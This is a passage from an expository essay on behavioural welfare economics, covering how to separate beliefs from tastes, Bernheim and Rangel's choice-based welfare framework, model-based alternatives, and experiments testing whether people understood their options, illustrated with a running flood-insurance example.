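Measuring beliefs was not enough to separate them from tastes, because the two were correlated. Comparing students' answers before and after they see pay figures solves this only if the figures change their beliefs and nothing else that affects their choices. Wiswall and Zafar acknowledge that seeing the figures might also make students give pay more weight or change how they imagine the jobs.

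In their full model, which also includes expectations about work and marriage, tastes for particular subjects account for most of the choice of major. They estimate that the information benefited students by the equivalent of $6,267 a year on average. A few very large values raise this average, which falls to $1,759 when gains and losses above $20,000 are excluded. The median student gained nothing, since about a third didn't change their plans at all.

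By the same measure, 22% of students ended up worse off, which is odd because they received only accurate information. Wiswall and Zafar suggest that the model may describe some students poorly, and that some revised their beliefs in strange ways. The measure may also partly explain this result, because it leaves out students' fixed tastes for subjects. Suppose a student would enjoy the humanities more but leans towards business because she overestimates the pay. When she learns the actual pay, she moves towards the humanities. If business still pays somewhat better, the measure counts her move as a loss, even though it brings her closer to her informed preference.

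### Rounding and noise

People favour round numbers when they report probabilities. Koşar and O'Dea note that answers cluster at 0%, 50% and 100%, and that some people seem to say 50% when they don't know or don't understand the question. Before seeing the earnings figures, 36% of Wiswall and Zafar's students gave economics and business a chance of exactly 0% or 100%, and 54% did so for engineering and computer science. Fewer did so afterwards, so some had probably been less certain than they claimed.

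Zeros cause a problem for models that use the logarithm of the odds, because zero has no logarithm. Wiswall and Zafar replaced 0% with 0.1%. A student who wrote 0% but meant 2% then appears to be only a twentieth as likely to choose the major as she really is. Asher Blass, Saul Lach and Manski avoid this by fitting their model to the median answer instead of the mean. A zero normally stays on the same side of the median whether it is replaced with 0.1% or 1%, so the estimate doesn't change. Wiswall and Zafar cite Blass, Lach and Manski's work as a reason for keeping the zeros, but fit their own model by least squares, which gives extreme values a lot of weight.

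Rounding may have little effect on an average over hundreds of people, but it is riskier when the analyst is correcting one person's choice. In the flood example, a rounded answer can reverse the conclusion.

Random errors in people's answers can also distort an estimate of their tastes. If reported risks are mostly noise, women who report a high risk of pregnancy will behave much like those who report a low one, and the model will imply that they don't much mind becoming pregnant. Wiswall and Zafar checked for noise by asking a control group the same questions twice without giving them any information. The answers were so consistent that noise would shrink an estimate from a single round by only 1.6%. However, people can also repeat an answer they made up the first time. Noise distorts before-and-after comparisons more, because subtracting one answer from the other removes the stable part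 of a student's belief but leaves the noise. Wiswall and Zafar argue that even fairly large errors could not explain a fall in the estimate from 1.6% to 0.15%.

### Whether people act on the beliefs they state

The householder might sincerely tell a researcher that the chance of a flood is 10%, yet not think about floods when her insurance comes up for renewal. Her answer would then accurately report her belief but would not explain her choice.

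Most of the evidence that people act on their stated beliefs is indirect. Koşar and O'Dea describe several studies in which models that used stated beliefs predicted behaviour better than models that assumed correct beliefs. Bellemare and colleagues found this for offers in the ultimatum game, including offers they had not used to fit the model. De Bresser found that people's estimates of how long they would live helped explain how a Dutch pension reform affected retirement. These results are encouraging, but the assumption of correct beliefs is often so wrong that even a rough measure of what people think could predict behaviour better.

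Some people may also answer to express an attitude. Democrats and Republicans report very different chances that a candidate will win, but Tsakas notes that they may disagree less than their answers suggest. If their answers partly express support for their own candidate, an analyst who takes them literally will correct beliefs that the respondents don't hold.

Better evidence comes from changing a belief and seeing whether behaviour follows, as Miller and colleagues tried to do. The women might have changed their answers to please the interviewer. That should have changed the link between their stated beliefs and intentions after they received the information, but the researchers found no sign of such a change among the women who had underestimated their risk. When Wiswall and Zafar surveyed some of their students again in 2012, the students' beliefs and choices were more closely related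 to the answers they had given after seeing the earnings figures than to their original answers. This suggests that the new beliefs had lasted and continued to matter.

Even when people act on their stated beliefs, an analyst can overestimate how much those beliefs affect their choices. Koşar and O'Dea warn that surveys often measure expectations in more detail than other influences on a decision, so a model may attribute to beliefs what is due to something the survey left out. Suppose the householder underestimates the chance of a flood but also can't pay the 200-dollar premium when it is due. If the analyst asks only about the flood, he will wrongly predict that she would buy the cover once she knew the odds.

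## Deciding which choices to rely on

An analyst can avoid measuring the householder's beliefs by relying on choices she makes with correct information. He then doesn't need to separate her beliefs from her tastes, but he has to decide which choices to rely on and what to conclude if they still conflict.

### Menus and frames

The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008) offer a framework for both tasks in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. They describe a choice situation as a menu, which is the set of options on offer, paired with an *ancillary condition*. An ancillary condition, or frame, is a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that the analyst treats as irrelevant to the chooser's welfare. Examples are the wording of an offer, the time at which she decides, and which option she gets if she does nothing. The householder's menu is to buy the cover for 200 or to decline, and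 she could face it in a renewal letter, on a website or in a meeting with a broker.

One option, x, ranks above another, y, if she never chooses y when x is available. Bernheim and Rangel call this the *unambiguous choice relation* and write it $P^*$. If $C(X,d)$ stands for the options she is willing to choose from menu $X$ under ancillary condition $d$, then

$$x\,P^*\,y \quad\text{exactly when}\quad y \notin C(X,d)\ \text{ for every } (X,d) \text{ in } G \text{ with } x \text{ and } y \text{ in } X.$$

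$G$ is the *welfare-relevant domain*, the set of choice situations that the analyst accepts as evidence of what is good for her.

Under this relation, a single conflicting choice leaves two options unranked. Bernheim and Rangel imagine a shopper who takes strawberry jam whenever the shop offers one other flavour, but takes nothing when it offers thirty flavours. She has chosen strawberry jam over nothing and nothing over strawberry jam, so neither ranks above the other. They think this is right, since one could argue either that taking nothing is best for her because she chose it from the full range, or that strawberry is best because she chose it when the decision was less overwhelming.

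### A range instead of a price

The relation can still be informative when choices conflict. Suppose the lowest price at which someone would sell an object varies between 3 and 5 dollars, depending on the frame. In every frame, she keeps the object when offered 2 dollars and sells it when offered 6, so keeping it ranks above 2 dollars and below 6. When offered 4 dollars, she sells in some frames and refuses in others, so keeping the object and receiving 4 dollars are unranked. Bernheim concludes that owning the object is worth at least 3 dollars to her and no more than 5. Giving her one is clearly worthwhile if it costs 2 dollars and clearly not if it costs 6, but her choices don't determine whether it is worthwhile at 4.

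A range like this could easily be too wide to use, but Bernheim describes a study of retirement plans, carried out with Fradkin and Popov, in which it was narrow enough. Workers tend to stay at whatever contribution rate their employer sets as the default, as though changing it were extremely costly. The best default depended surprisingly little on which frame the analyst trusted, even though most explanations of this behaviour imply that the apparent cost would be very small in some other frame. This is because only workers who leave the default incur the cost, and they are mostly people for whom the apparent cost is low anyway.

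### Why the ranking has no cycles

If a welfare ranking put A above B, B above C and C above A, it would be useless for choosing among the three, because whichever one the analyst recommended, another would rank above it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their relation can't contain such a cycle if the chooser picks something from every menu and the welfare-relevant domain includes a menu of exactly the options in the supposed cycle.

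Suppose there were a cycle, with $x_1$ above $x_2$, $x_2$ above $x_3$, and so on down to $x_N$, which ranks above $x_1$. Suppose also that she faces the menu $\{x_1,\dots,x_N\}$.

1. She doesn't choose $x_2$, because $x_1$ is available.
2. She doesn't choose $x_3$, because $x_2$ is available, and the same reasoning rules out every option down to $x_N$.
3. She doesn't choose $x_1$, because $x_N$ is available.

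She therefore chooses nothing, which contradicts the condition that she always picks something.

Without the condition about the menu, the relation can be cyclic. Suppose that, offered two options at a time, she takes A over B, B over C, and C over A. If those are the only situations in the domain, the relation forms a cycle. Now add the menu of all three, and suppose she takes A from it. She has chosen A when C was available, so C no longer ranks above A, which breaks the cycle. A still ranks above B and B above C, but A and C are unranked. The analyst need not have seen her choose from all three, but he does need a reliable way to predict what she would take.

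An analyst who removes choices from the domain can therefore lose this guarantee. If he removed every situation in which both x and y were available, it would be trivially true that the chooser never chose either one over the other. Each would then rank above the other, forming a cycle.

### Selecting choices, then ranking options

Bernheim's later version of the framework has two steps. The analyst first selects the welfare-relevant domain, keeping only the choices that merit deference. He then applies the unambiguous choice relation to what is left. Bernheim gives three requirements for any ranking used in the second step:

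- It has no cycles.
- If she never chooses y when x is available, x ranks above y.
- If she chooses x from a menu in the domain, nothing else on that menu ranks above x.

He shows that $P^*$ is the only ranking that meets all three requirements. By the second requirement, any acceptable ranking must include everything in $P^*$. If $P^*$ doesn't rank x above y, then in some situation in the domain she chose y when x was available, so by the third requirement an acceptable ranking can't put x above y either.

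The third requirement matters most, and it is reasonable only if the analyst has already removed every mistake he can identify. Bernheim defends it by arguing that any evidence that could show a choice to be mistaken was admissible in the first step, so nothing should be left to overrule by the second. The second step is therefore almost mechanical, and whether the result is an informed preference depends on the first.

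### The flood example

Suppose the householder has a leaflet with the hydrologists' figure of 30% but has never read it. She might face the decision in any of three frames: a renewal letter that leaves out the odds, a letter that reprints the old flood map, or a briefing in which a hydrologist goes through the leaflet with her until she accepts the figure. She values money equally whether or not there is a flood, and she believes the chance of one is 10% unless she gets the briefing. She will therefore pay up to 100 for the cover after either letter and up to 300 after the briefing.

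| Frames in the domain | Her choices at a price of 200 | Ranking | Value of the cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both letters | Declines both times | Declining above buying | 100 |
| Both letters and the briefing | Declines twice, buys once | None | 100 to 300 |
| The briefing alone | Buys | Buying above declining | 300 |

If she is misinformed in every frame, the relation ranks declining above buying, although declining costs her 100 a year on average. The relation doesn't use the true chance of a flood, so a mistake she makes in every frame looks the same as a taste. *Behavioral Decisions and Welfare* (Dalton and Ghosal, 2011) gives a similar case. A man gains 1 from drinking alcohol and loses 2 from being drunk. He decides as though drinking had no effect on whether he is drunk, so drinking always looks better by 1. He drinks every time and ends up at −1, when he could have had 0 by abstaining.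 His choices are consistent, and the relation ranks drinking above abstaining.

Adding the briefing makes the options unranked at a price of 200. But at 50 she buys in all three frames, and at 350 she declines in all three, so at both prices the relation matches her informed preference even with no choices removed. It fails to rank the options only between 100 and 300, where her false belief changes what she does.

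To get a ranking at 200, the analyst has to remove the two letters, but removing choices is not enough by itself. Bernheim and Rangel point out that shrinking the domain can add rankings but never removes one, so a ranking based on misinformed choices survives until the analyst adds an informed choice that contradicts it. Once the briefing is added, the choices no longer all favour declining, and buying ranks above declining when the letters are removed. The framework recovers her informed preference only because of the rule that removes the letters.

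The advantage of this approach is that the analyst doesn't need to know why she declined. In the earlier Reading B, the householder already believed 30% but had less use for money after a flood. She would still decline after the briefing, and the relation would correctly rank declining above buying. The analyst would therefore reach the right answer under either reading. He wouldn't have to measure her belief or restrict her tastes, as some other methods require, but he would have to be able to observe or predict what she does when informed.

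The unread leaflet matters because Bernheim and Rangel define the menu by the information available to the chooser, and Bernheim uses the same standard to decide whether the chooser made a mistake. Because the leaflet is in her house, she faces the same menu in all three frames, a policy with a 30% chance of paying out. If the old map had been her only evidence, the briefing would have given her a new menu, and her earlier refusals would not be evidence about it. The analyst would still recommend buying, based on the briefing alone.

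### Which choices to remove

Bernheim and Rangel's main rule is to discard a choice if the chooser misunderstood what the options were. In their example, a man picks x when someone describes the options aloud, and y when part of the description is in writing. If he had to read the written part in a dark room, the analyst should follow the choice of x. Evidence other than choices, such as a test of what he understood, can justify discarding a choice, but the analyst still bases the recommendation on something he chose.

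They also consider rules that don't depend on what the chooser understood, and these do badly in the flood example. One is to follow whatever she does most often. She declines in two frames out of three, so this rule would keep the refusals and discard the purchase. Bernheim and Rangel object that counting frames is meaningless because analysts can create as many as they like. For example, a second version of the letter in a different typeface would add another refusal. They also say that a rare frame may be the one that best helps people decide well, as the briefing does here.

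Another idea is to ask the chooser which of her own choices to follow. Suppose someone decides in the morning to skip dessert that evening, then orders it at dinner. If we ask her the day before which decision should count, her answer is also a decision made ahead of time, so it can't settle whether decisions made ahead are better than decisions made at the table. Adding her answer to the domain also can't produce a new ranking, because extra choices can add conflicts but can't remove them. The analyst would have to give her answer priority over the choices it was about, and Bernheim and Rangel see no justification for this that isn't circular. They would keep both dessert decisions and leave the options unranked.

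Relying only on choices between two options is more promising, since people probably understand those best. But the proof requires larger menus, which a set of pairs may not include, so the ranking can have cycles.

### Telling a frame from something people care about

All this assumes that the analyst knows which features of a situation are frames. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if somebody else made the choice. A car's colour is the same whoever chooses the car, so it belongs to the option. The hour at which a person chooses is a frame, because it no longer applies once an official chooses for her.

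Bernheim applies this to lunch. Norman has to order a sandwich or a salad a week in advance, and his choice may depend on whether he orders at 1 pm, when he has just eaten, or at 4 pm, when he is hungry. If he cares only about what he eats, the hour is a frame, his choices conflict, and the relation leaves sandwich and salad unranked. But he may also care about what he orders and when. "A salad that I ordered at one o'clock" and "a salad that I ordered at four" are then different options, and his choices are consistent. However, those choices don't help anyone ordering on his behalf, since he has never chosen between a sandwich and a salad that someone else ordered.

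Bernheim recommends assuming that people care about the circumstances of a choice only for their effect on what they choose. He calls this the least problematic route to a usable framework, but that is an argument from convenience and doesn't show that Norman is indifferent to how he orders. Bernheim does allow for evidence. A condition counts as a frame if it demonstrably confuses people, and an analyst can also ask people what they care about. He thinks their answers are safer than reports of happiness, because the analyst needs to know only whether something matters to them, not how much.

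The distinction between frame and outcome can be subtle. Norman's hunger when he orders is part of the frame, but Bernheim and Rangel count his hunger when the food arrives as part of the outcome, because it affects what the meal is worth to him.

For the householder, the wording of a leaflet is usually easy to classify. If the analyst buys the cover for her, it no longer matters whether the leaflet called the premium a loss or the price of protection. But suppose a leaflet full of photographs makes her dread every heavy rain, and being insured would calm her. She would need that relief no matter who bought the policy, so it is part of what the policy gives her. An analyst who dismissed the photographs as a frame would leave out this benefit.

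Dalton and Ghosal reject the usual classification for states of mind such as mood, temptation and drunkenness. They count these states as part of a person's welfare and ask whether she took into account how her action would change them. On their account, the relation's ranking matches her welfare when she chooses as she would have if she had taken those changes into account, but they show that this is not typical.

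### When a model of the chooser does better

Other economists think the framework loses too much by not explaining why choices conflict. In *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, Manzini and Mariotti (2014) argue for "model-based" approaches over "model-less" ones, though they acknowledge that models have their own problems. Kőszegi and Rabin's treatment of the gambler's fallacy is model-based because it infers people's tastes from their choices by assuming they make a certain error.

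Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, show how a model of the way someone chooses can settle a ranking that his choices alone leave open. A person repeatedly chooses from lists of options in alphabetical order. On Mondays he takes C if it is listed and otherwise A. On Fridays he takes A if it is listed and otherwise C. The unambiguous choice relation can't rank A and C. But suppose he goes down the list and stops at the first option that is good enough, or takes the best one if none is, and that his standards vary from day to day. On Mondays he passed over A to reach C, so A wasn't good enough and he must prefer C. His taking A on Fridays shows only that A came first and his standards were lower.

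They also give a case in which the relation ranks two options against the chooser's tastes. A woman ranks four options on two occasions:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First occasion | C | B | A | D |
| Second occasion | D | B | A | C |
| A true ranking that fits both | C | A | B | D |

B is above A both times, so if she chose according to these rankings, she would never take A when B was available, and the relation would put B above A. Suppose, however, that whenever she mistakenly reverses two options, she also reverses everything between them. If her true ranking is C, A, B, D, then she put B ahead of A by mistake both times, first by swapping the neighbours A and B, and then by turning the whole list upside down.

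Rubinstein and Salant prove that only two true rankings are consistent with both of her answers, the one in the table and D, A, B, C, and both have A above B. If her true ranking were instead C, B, A, D, her first answer would be correct, but her second would reverse A and C. Because B lies between them, she should then also have put A above B, and she didn't.

Her pattern of mistakes is rather contrived, but ordinary inattention can produce the same result. Suppose a comparison website puts a heavily advertised policy, X, on its first page whenever X is for sale, which pushes policy Y onto a second page that the householder never opens. She will never choose Y when X is available, even if she would like Y much better. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, construct an example in which the relation contradicts the preference of someone who overlooks options.

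They also offer a way to infer such a person's preferences. They assume that removing an option she hasn't noticed doesn't change which others she notices. Now suppose she chooses X from a list that includes Z, but switches to something else when Z is removed. Removing Z changed which options she noticed, so she must have noticed Z. She chose X anyway, so she prefers X to Z. This inference works only when removing an unchosen option changes the choice, so this method can leave options unranked as well.

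### Bernheim's reply

The first step of the two-step framework should remove the householder's choice in the website case, because she believed she was choosing from the policies on the first page and so misperceived her menu. Masatlioglu and colleagues note that Bernheim and Rangel had allowed for this. Similarly, if the woman with the four options was confused on both occasions, an analyst who knew this would not have applied the relation to either answer.

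Bernheim objects more broadly that models require economists to take a stand on things they don't know. He says that Rubinstein and Salant, in their earlier work on choices from lists, assume the process and leave others to find out whether people really decide that way. He would ask for evidence, such as eye-tracking data showing that people overlook items lower down. He also thinks an analyst can often manage with less. If the order of a list affects choices among three or more options but not between two, the analyst can rely on the choices between two without knowing what goes wrong in the longer lists. Where a model has good support, the analyst can use it in the first step to decide which choices to remove.

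This reply works better when the person also makes some choices with a correct understanding of the menu. The woman makes none, so removing both of her answers gets rid of the wrong ranking of A and B without supplying the right one, which the model recovers. Similarly, an analyst who knows what the householder believed before her briefing and can restrict her tastes can correct her misinformed refusals, but a rule that removes those refusals discards the evidence they contain.

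Bernheim and Rangel accept that an analyst who understood someone's thinking well enough could treat that person's mistaken choice as a correct choice from the menu they believed they faced. They suspect that economics, neuroscience and psychology can't provide that understanding in most cases. That was a fair judgment in 2008, and it is still a good reason to prefer informed choices where they exist. Otherwise, the analyst has to use a model or find other evidence. Applied economists seem increasingly willing to use models. *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* (Rees-Jones, 2024) describes a growing body of work that models both people's welfare and the forces, including incorrect beliefs, that lead them to decide unwisely.

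### Welfare from prices alone

A model may need very little data if its assumptions hold. For example, *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (Patel, 2025) studies people who either buy a single good or go without. Each person ignores the good if its price is above a personal threshold. The thresholds differ, but everyone has the same income and preferences. As long as some people consider the good at every price, the lowest price at which nobody buys it equals its value to each of them.

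Suppose 60% of householders buy flood cover at 200, 40% buy at 250, and sales stop when the price reaches 300. On Patel's assumptions, the cover is worth 300 to everyone, including those who never buy it. If the price rises from 200 to 250, 40% of householders pay 50 more. Another 20% stop noticing the cover and lose something worth 100 more than they paid for it. The average loss across all householders is 0.4 × 50 + 0.2 × 100 = 40.

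A standard model assumes that everyone pays attention and that differences in buying reflect differences in taste. Under this model, the 20% who dropped out valued the cover at between 200 and 250, so they lost at most 50 each, and the average loss was no more than 30. Patel proves that when both models fit the same data, the standard one always understates the harm from a price rise.

Patel's method makes the strong assumption that householders have identical preferences. If they value the cover differently, the price at which sales stop shows only what the keenest buyer would pay. The method corrects for inattention but not for false beliefs. If every householder thought the chance of a flood was 10%, sales would stop at 100, and an analyst using the method would conclude that the cover was worth 100 to them instead of 300.

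## Testing whether the chooser understood the options

An analyst who relies on informed choices has to distinguish them from uninformed ones. In the flood example, we assumed that the briefing had informed the householder and the letters had not. With a real householder, the analyst has to find out what she understood. He also needs a definition of a mistake that he can apply before he knows what she wants.

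### Defining a mistake without knowing the taste

Many economists define a mistaken choice as one that goes against the chooser's true preferences. Bernheim objects that this definition quickly becomes circular. Suppose the analyst says the householder's refusal was a mistake because she really prefers to have the cover. His only evidence for that preference is what she chooses when she isn't mistaken, so he needs to know which choices are mistakes before he can learn the preferences that were supposed to identify them.

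Bernheim starts with a choice that nobody doubts is a mistake. American pedestrians in London sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that British traffic comes from the right. If one of them steps in front of a bus, a bystander will pull him back and expect to be thanked. It is harder to say objectively why he was mistaken. Calling his choice "obviously stupid" doesn't give us a standard, and if we rely on his regret, we favour his later view over his earlier one without giving a reason.

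Bernheim's definition has two parts:

1. The person chose on the basis of a view of the options, or of what they lead to, that conflicts with the information available to her. Bernheim calls this *characterization failure*.
2. She would choose differently from the same options in a setting where that failure doesn't occur.

Neither part of the test mentions the chooser's preferences. The pedestrian meets both parts, because he acted as though the road were clear and would have waited if he had seen the bus. The householder who didn't read the leaflet also meets both, and buys the cover after the briefing.

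The second part is there because a false belief can still lead to the right choice. At a price of 350, the householder would decline with or without the briefing. Declining without it wouldn't be a mistake, but she would be right by luck, so the analyst shouldn't treat that refusal as evidence of her tastes.

This definition avoids the circularity, but it still requires an assumption about what people want. The analyst has to know what the chooser cares about, because a misunderstanding matters only if it concerns one of those things. He doesn't have to know how much she cares about each, so he assumes much less than a full ranking.

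### Three ways to choose badly

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, place characterization failure within a general account of choice. Someone has to pick an action $x$ from a set $X$. Given her information $I$, each action leads to various consequences with certain probabilities, written $F(\cdot \mid x, I)$. Her own objectives, $u$, attach a value to each such set of prospects. The best she can do is

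$$\max_{x\in X}\; u\big(F(\cdot \mid x, I)\big)$$

She can go wrong in any part of this formula:

- **Characterization failure.** She thinks her options are some other set, $Z$, or that they lead to other prospects, $G$. The householder who overlooks the leaflet is an example.
- **Judgment failure.** She weighs the consequences by some other objective, $v$, instead of $u$.
- **Optimization failure.** She understands the options and applies the right objective, but doesn't find or choose the best one. For instance, she may knowingly compare only three of the twelve policies on sale.

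Bernheim and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove a judgment failure. For example, a critic might claim that people who consume sugary drinks give too little weight to their health. The critic might show that they don't think about health when they buy, underestimate the risks, or don't realise what illness would do to their lives. Each of these is a characterization failure, not a judgment failure. If someone knows all the consequences and still thinks the drinks are worth it, the critic has no further facts to offer.

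Optimization failures can happen, but they are hard to detect. Someone who finds it tiring to work out how she feels about a risk may take whichever option pays more on average, even if she could answer every factual question about her options correctly. Her shortcut may be sensible given the effort it saves, so Bernheim and colleagues call such choices *improvable* instead of mistaken. They are improvable because a planner with her objectives and unlimited capacity to calculate would choose differently.

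Because factual questions can't reveal every failure, economists have also tried broader tests. Bernheim and colleagues worry more about tests that reject sound choices than about tests that miss bad ones. A second test can catch what the first missed, but an analyst who wrongly discards a sound choice may overrule someone who understood the options.

### Tickets in a bag

Bernheim and colleagues compared three tests in a series of experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. In a typical risky task, a participant chooses between two bags of coloured tickets. Every ticket in the first bag pays $14. Half the tickets in the second pay $30 and the rest pay nothing, so a draw from it pays $15 on average. The experimenters draw one ticket from the bag she chooses.

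Across tasks, the chance of winning $30 ranged from 10% to 90%, and the sure amount was $1 above or below the gamble's average payout. Someone who cared only about the average would therefore take the sure amount half the time. People usually take it more often, which economists call *small-stakes risk aversion*.

In other tasks, the experimenters divided the chance of winning from each bag by five. The choice above would become a 20% chance of $14 against a 10% chance of $30. People become more willing to take the riskier bag after this change, a pattern known as the *common ratio effect*. Under expected utility theory, the change can't affect which bag is better, because it shrinks each bag's advantage over winning nothing by the same proportion. Economists still disagree about whether these two patterns reflect tastes or errors.

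Each risky task had a risk-free counterpart. In the risk-free version of the example, every ticket in the first bag still pays $14, and every ticket in the second pays 0.5 × $30. The participant only has to work out that the second bag pays $15. If she takes the $14, she has made an error whatever her attitude to risk.

The three tests were:

- **Comprehension tables.** For each bag, the participant writes down the chance of drawing each colour and what it pays. The analyst discards choices that go with an incorrect table.
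- **Stated confidence.** After each choice, she says how confident she is in it, from 0 to 100. The analyst distrusts choices made with low confidence.
- **Pattern matching.** The analyst checks whether a pattern in people's risky choices also appears in the risk-free tasks, where it can only be an error. If it does, he concludes that it is an error in both.

The main experiment had 999 participants, who each made 20 choices. About two thirds filled in the tables for each task just before choosing. The others made all their choices first.

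### What the tables caught

The risk-free tasks have right answers, so they show how well the tables work. This is how every 100 risk-free choices divided among people who filled in the tables first:

| | Took the larger amount | Took the smaller amount |
|---|---|---|
| Table correct | 74.5 | 2.7 |
| Table incorrect | 14.9 | 7.9 |

When people filled in the table correctly, 97% of their choices were right, compared with 65% when they filled it in incorrectly. An incorrect table is therefore a strong warning that the choice may be wrong. But people had filled in the table correctly for about a quarter of the wrong choices (2.7 of 10.6), so an analyst who relied on the tables would have missed those errors.

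He would also have discarded the 14.9 right choices made with incorrect tables. Bernheim and colleagues don't see this as a problem, because they think people who misunderstand a task can get it right only by chance. That seems too strong, since guessing would make 50% of these choices right, not 65%. Some of these people probably made a small mistake in the table that didn't change which bag looked better.

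Bernheim and colleagues suggest that people who wrote down both amounts correctly and then took the smaller didn't trust their own arithmetic. When only the second bag required a calculation, 68% of these errors favoured the first, compared with 57% when both bags required one, which is too close to half to show a clear preference. Carelessness seems a less likely explanation for incorrect tables, because people spent longer on them than on correct ones, and paying for accuracy raised the share of correct risk-free tables only from 76% to 78%.

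In the risky tasks, where 11% of tables were incorrect, people took the sure amount 74% of the time. Their preference for the safer bag fell by 15 percentage points when the experimenters cut both chances, a pattern called the common ratio effect. Both patterns were stronger among people who understood the task, which suggests that misunderstanding did not cause them. People with correct tables took the sure amount 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those with incorrect tables, and their common ratio effect was 15 points, compared with 8.

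This is some evidence that the patterns are tastes. But the tables probably miss more errors here than in the risk-free tasks, where someone who has filled in the table only has to compare two numbers. Some participants took the gamble when the sure amount was a dollar above its average payout, then refused the same gamble when the sure amount was a dollar below. These reversals occurred in 6% of the pairs that allowed one, and both tables were correct in three quarters of the reversals. Some may have come from people who had little preference between the bags, but probably not all of them did.

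### Opposite verdicts on caution

The other two tests might detect errors that the tables miss, since neither requires the analyst to ask about the right facts. Bernheim and colleagues applied both to the participants who filled in their tables after choosing. In the risk-free row below, the "sure amount" is the amount that needed no calculation.

| | Took the sure amount | Common ratio effect |
|---|---|---|
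| Risky tasks, confidence below 50 | 43% | −15 points |
| Risky tasks, confidence of 50 or more | 78% | +19 points |
| All risky tasks | 76% | +17 points |
| Risk-free tasks | 64% | +14 points |

An analyst who discards choices made with low confidence would discard mostly bold ones, and would conclude that caution is a genuine preference. An analyst who uses pattern matching would conclude that caution is an error, because people behaved in much the same way when there was nothing to be cautious about. The first analyst would respect someone's refusal of a slightly favourable gamble, while the second would overrule it.

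### Why people lacked confidence

To find out what low confidence meant, Bernheim and colleagues gave 600 new participants eight possible reasons for it, each illustrated by a story about a man choosing between two social events. Four of the reasons suggest that the person thinks she could have decided better:

- She isn't sure she understood the options.
- She may have misapplied her own criteria.
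- She hasn't thought enough about what she wants.
- She used a mental shortcut that may have misled her.

The other four don't suggest this:

- She sees more than one right way to weigh the options.
- She can't tell how an outcome will feel.
- The option she chose may turn out badly.
- She likes both options about equally.

Participants rated how well each reason explained their doubts. For risky choices, a reason from the first group was rated highest 22% of the time, and one from the second group 87% of the time (the total exceeds 100% because of ties). For half of the choices, a top reason was that the chosen option might turn out badly. This explains why low confidence went with boldness, since someone can be sure that a gamble is worth taking and still be unsure that she will win.

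In the risk-free tasks, reasons from the first group came top 52% of the time, so the same confidence score means different things in different tasks. The problem remained when Bernheim and colleagues asked another 349 people, more precisely, how certain they were that their choice was their best decision, given their preferences and what they knew. With this question, the figures for risky choices were 38% and 81%.

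People may misreport the reasons for their doubts, just as they may misunderstand a question about confidence. But 83% of the 600 participants correctly classified at least three out of four practice cases. Also, anyone who rejects their explanations can't rule out reasons for doubt other than error, and so can't treat low confidence as a sign of error. It may be more useful to ask only whether people were sure they understood the options. Bernheim and colleagues suggest that it may be right to discard a choice if the person says she wasn't.

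### Why the errors matched

The similarity between risky and risk-free choices came mostly from people who thought the risk-free tasks were gambles. Pattern matching makes this confusion more likely, because the analyst has to make the two kinds of task look alike. People who filled in the tables first described at least one bag as having an uncertain payout in 12% of risk-free tables. In those tasks, people took the "sure" amount 71% of the time, with a common ratio effect of 23 points. In the rest, the figures were 53% and 4 points. People who believe they face a gamble will apply their usual caution, so we can't learn from these choices whether that caution is a mistake in real gambles.

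Bernheim and colleagues then told 300 new participants, in a red box on the screen, that the risk-free tasks involved no risk. These participants took the "sure" amount in 56% of risk-free tasks and 77% of risky ones, where they were as cautious as earlier participants.

Writing the second bag's payout as a formula may have made the risk-free tasks too easy by removing the step where people go wrong in both kinds of task. Bernheim and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, with 1,200 people, in a format used by the economist Ryan Oprea, who had concluded from pattern matching that such caution should count for little in judging welfare. Participants saw identical bags in both kinds of task. The risky tasks paid the value of one random ticket, and the risk-free tasks paid the average value of all the tickets. Participants took the "sure" amount in 60% of the risk-free tasks without a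 reminder that these involved no risk, and in 53% with the reminder. They still chose the smaller amount 27% of the time with the reminder, but their errors no longer looked like caution.

In these experiments, people who made no errors on a comprehension quiz showed hardly any caution in the risk-free tasks. Other critics had found something similar in Oprea's data, and he replied that quiz errors only identify inattentive people, who take the same shortcuts everywhere. If so, people who made no errors should also be less cautious in real gambles. In the 1,200-person experiment, they were slightly more cautious, taking the sure amount 81% of the time, compared with 75% for the others. Oprea found the reverse in his own data, so the question remains open.

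People's distrust of their own arithmetic, which they treat as a risk, seems to explain part of the remaining similarity. In an experiment with 375 people, when the second bag paid more, participants took it 93% of the time if only the first bag required a calculation, but 84% if only the second did. This explanation, too, is compatible with their caution about real gambles being a taste.

### Knowing about interest and using it

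A more promising approach is to describe the same option in two ways and see whether the person values it equally. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2021), in *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, used this to judge whether lessons on compound interest improve people's decisions. They might ask a participant how much money today he would consider as good as $20 in 36 days. Separately, they would ask how much money today he would consider as good as receiving, in 36 days, what $10 grows to at 2% a day, compounded daily, which is also about $20. They didn't tell participants that some of the offers were equivalent.

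If the chooser understands compound interest, he should value the investment and the plain version of it equally. Suppose he instead values the plain version at $15 and the investment at $11. If offered the investment for $12, he would refuse it and miss a $3 gain, since it is worth $15 to him. The most he can lose this way is $4, the difference between his two valuations.

Bernheim cautions that a gap alone doesn't show that either answer is wrong, or which one, because the two descriptions might draw attention to different things. If the man also fails a test on compound interest, the analyst has grounds to discard his valuation of the investment and keep the other.

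The analyst doesn't need to know why the man values $20 in 36 days at only $15. He may be too impatient, or wrongly doubt that the experimenters will pay. Ambuehl and colleagues show that when the sums are small, many such biases change both valuations by approximately the same proportion. The analyst can therefore still rank two courses by how much they reduce the gap. If a course also changes the plain valuation, the analyst can correct for this by dividing the gap by that valuation.

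Ambuehl and colleagues ran two experiments with online workers, 504 in 2014 and 401 in 2018. Some watched a video about compound interest, taken from a popular investment guide, while a control group learned about another financial topic. In the second experiment, participants also did practice problems and got individual feedback. Everyone then valued ten future payments in both forms and took a test.

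| | Video only | Video, practice and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Test answers correct, control group | 39% | 37% |
| Test answers correct, taught group | 68% | 69% |
| Value today of each future dollar described as an investment, control group | 59 cents | 60 cents |
| The same, taught group | 73 cents | 75 cents |
| Did the course improve decisions? | No | Yes |

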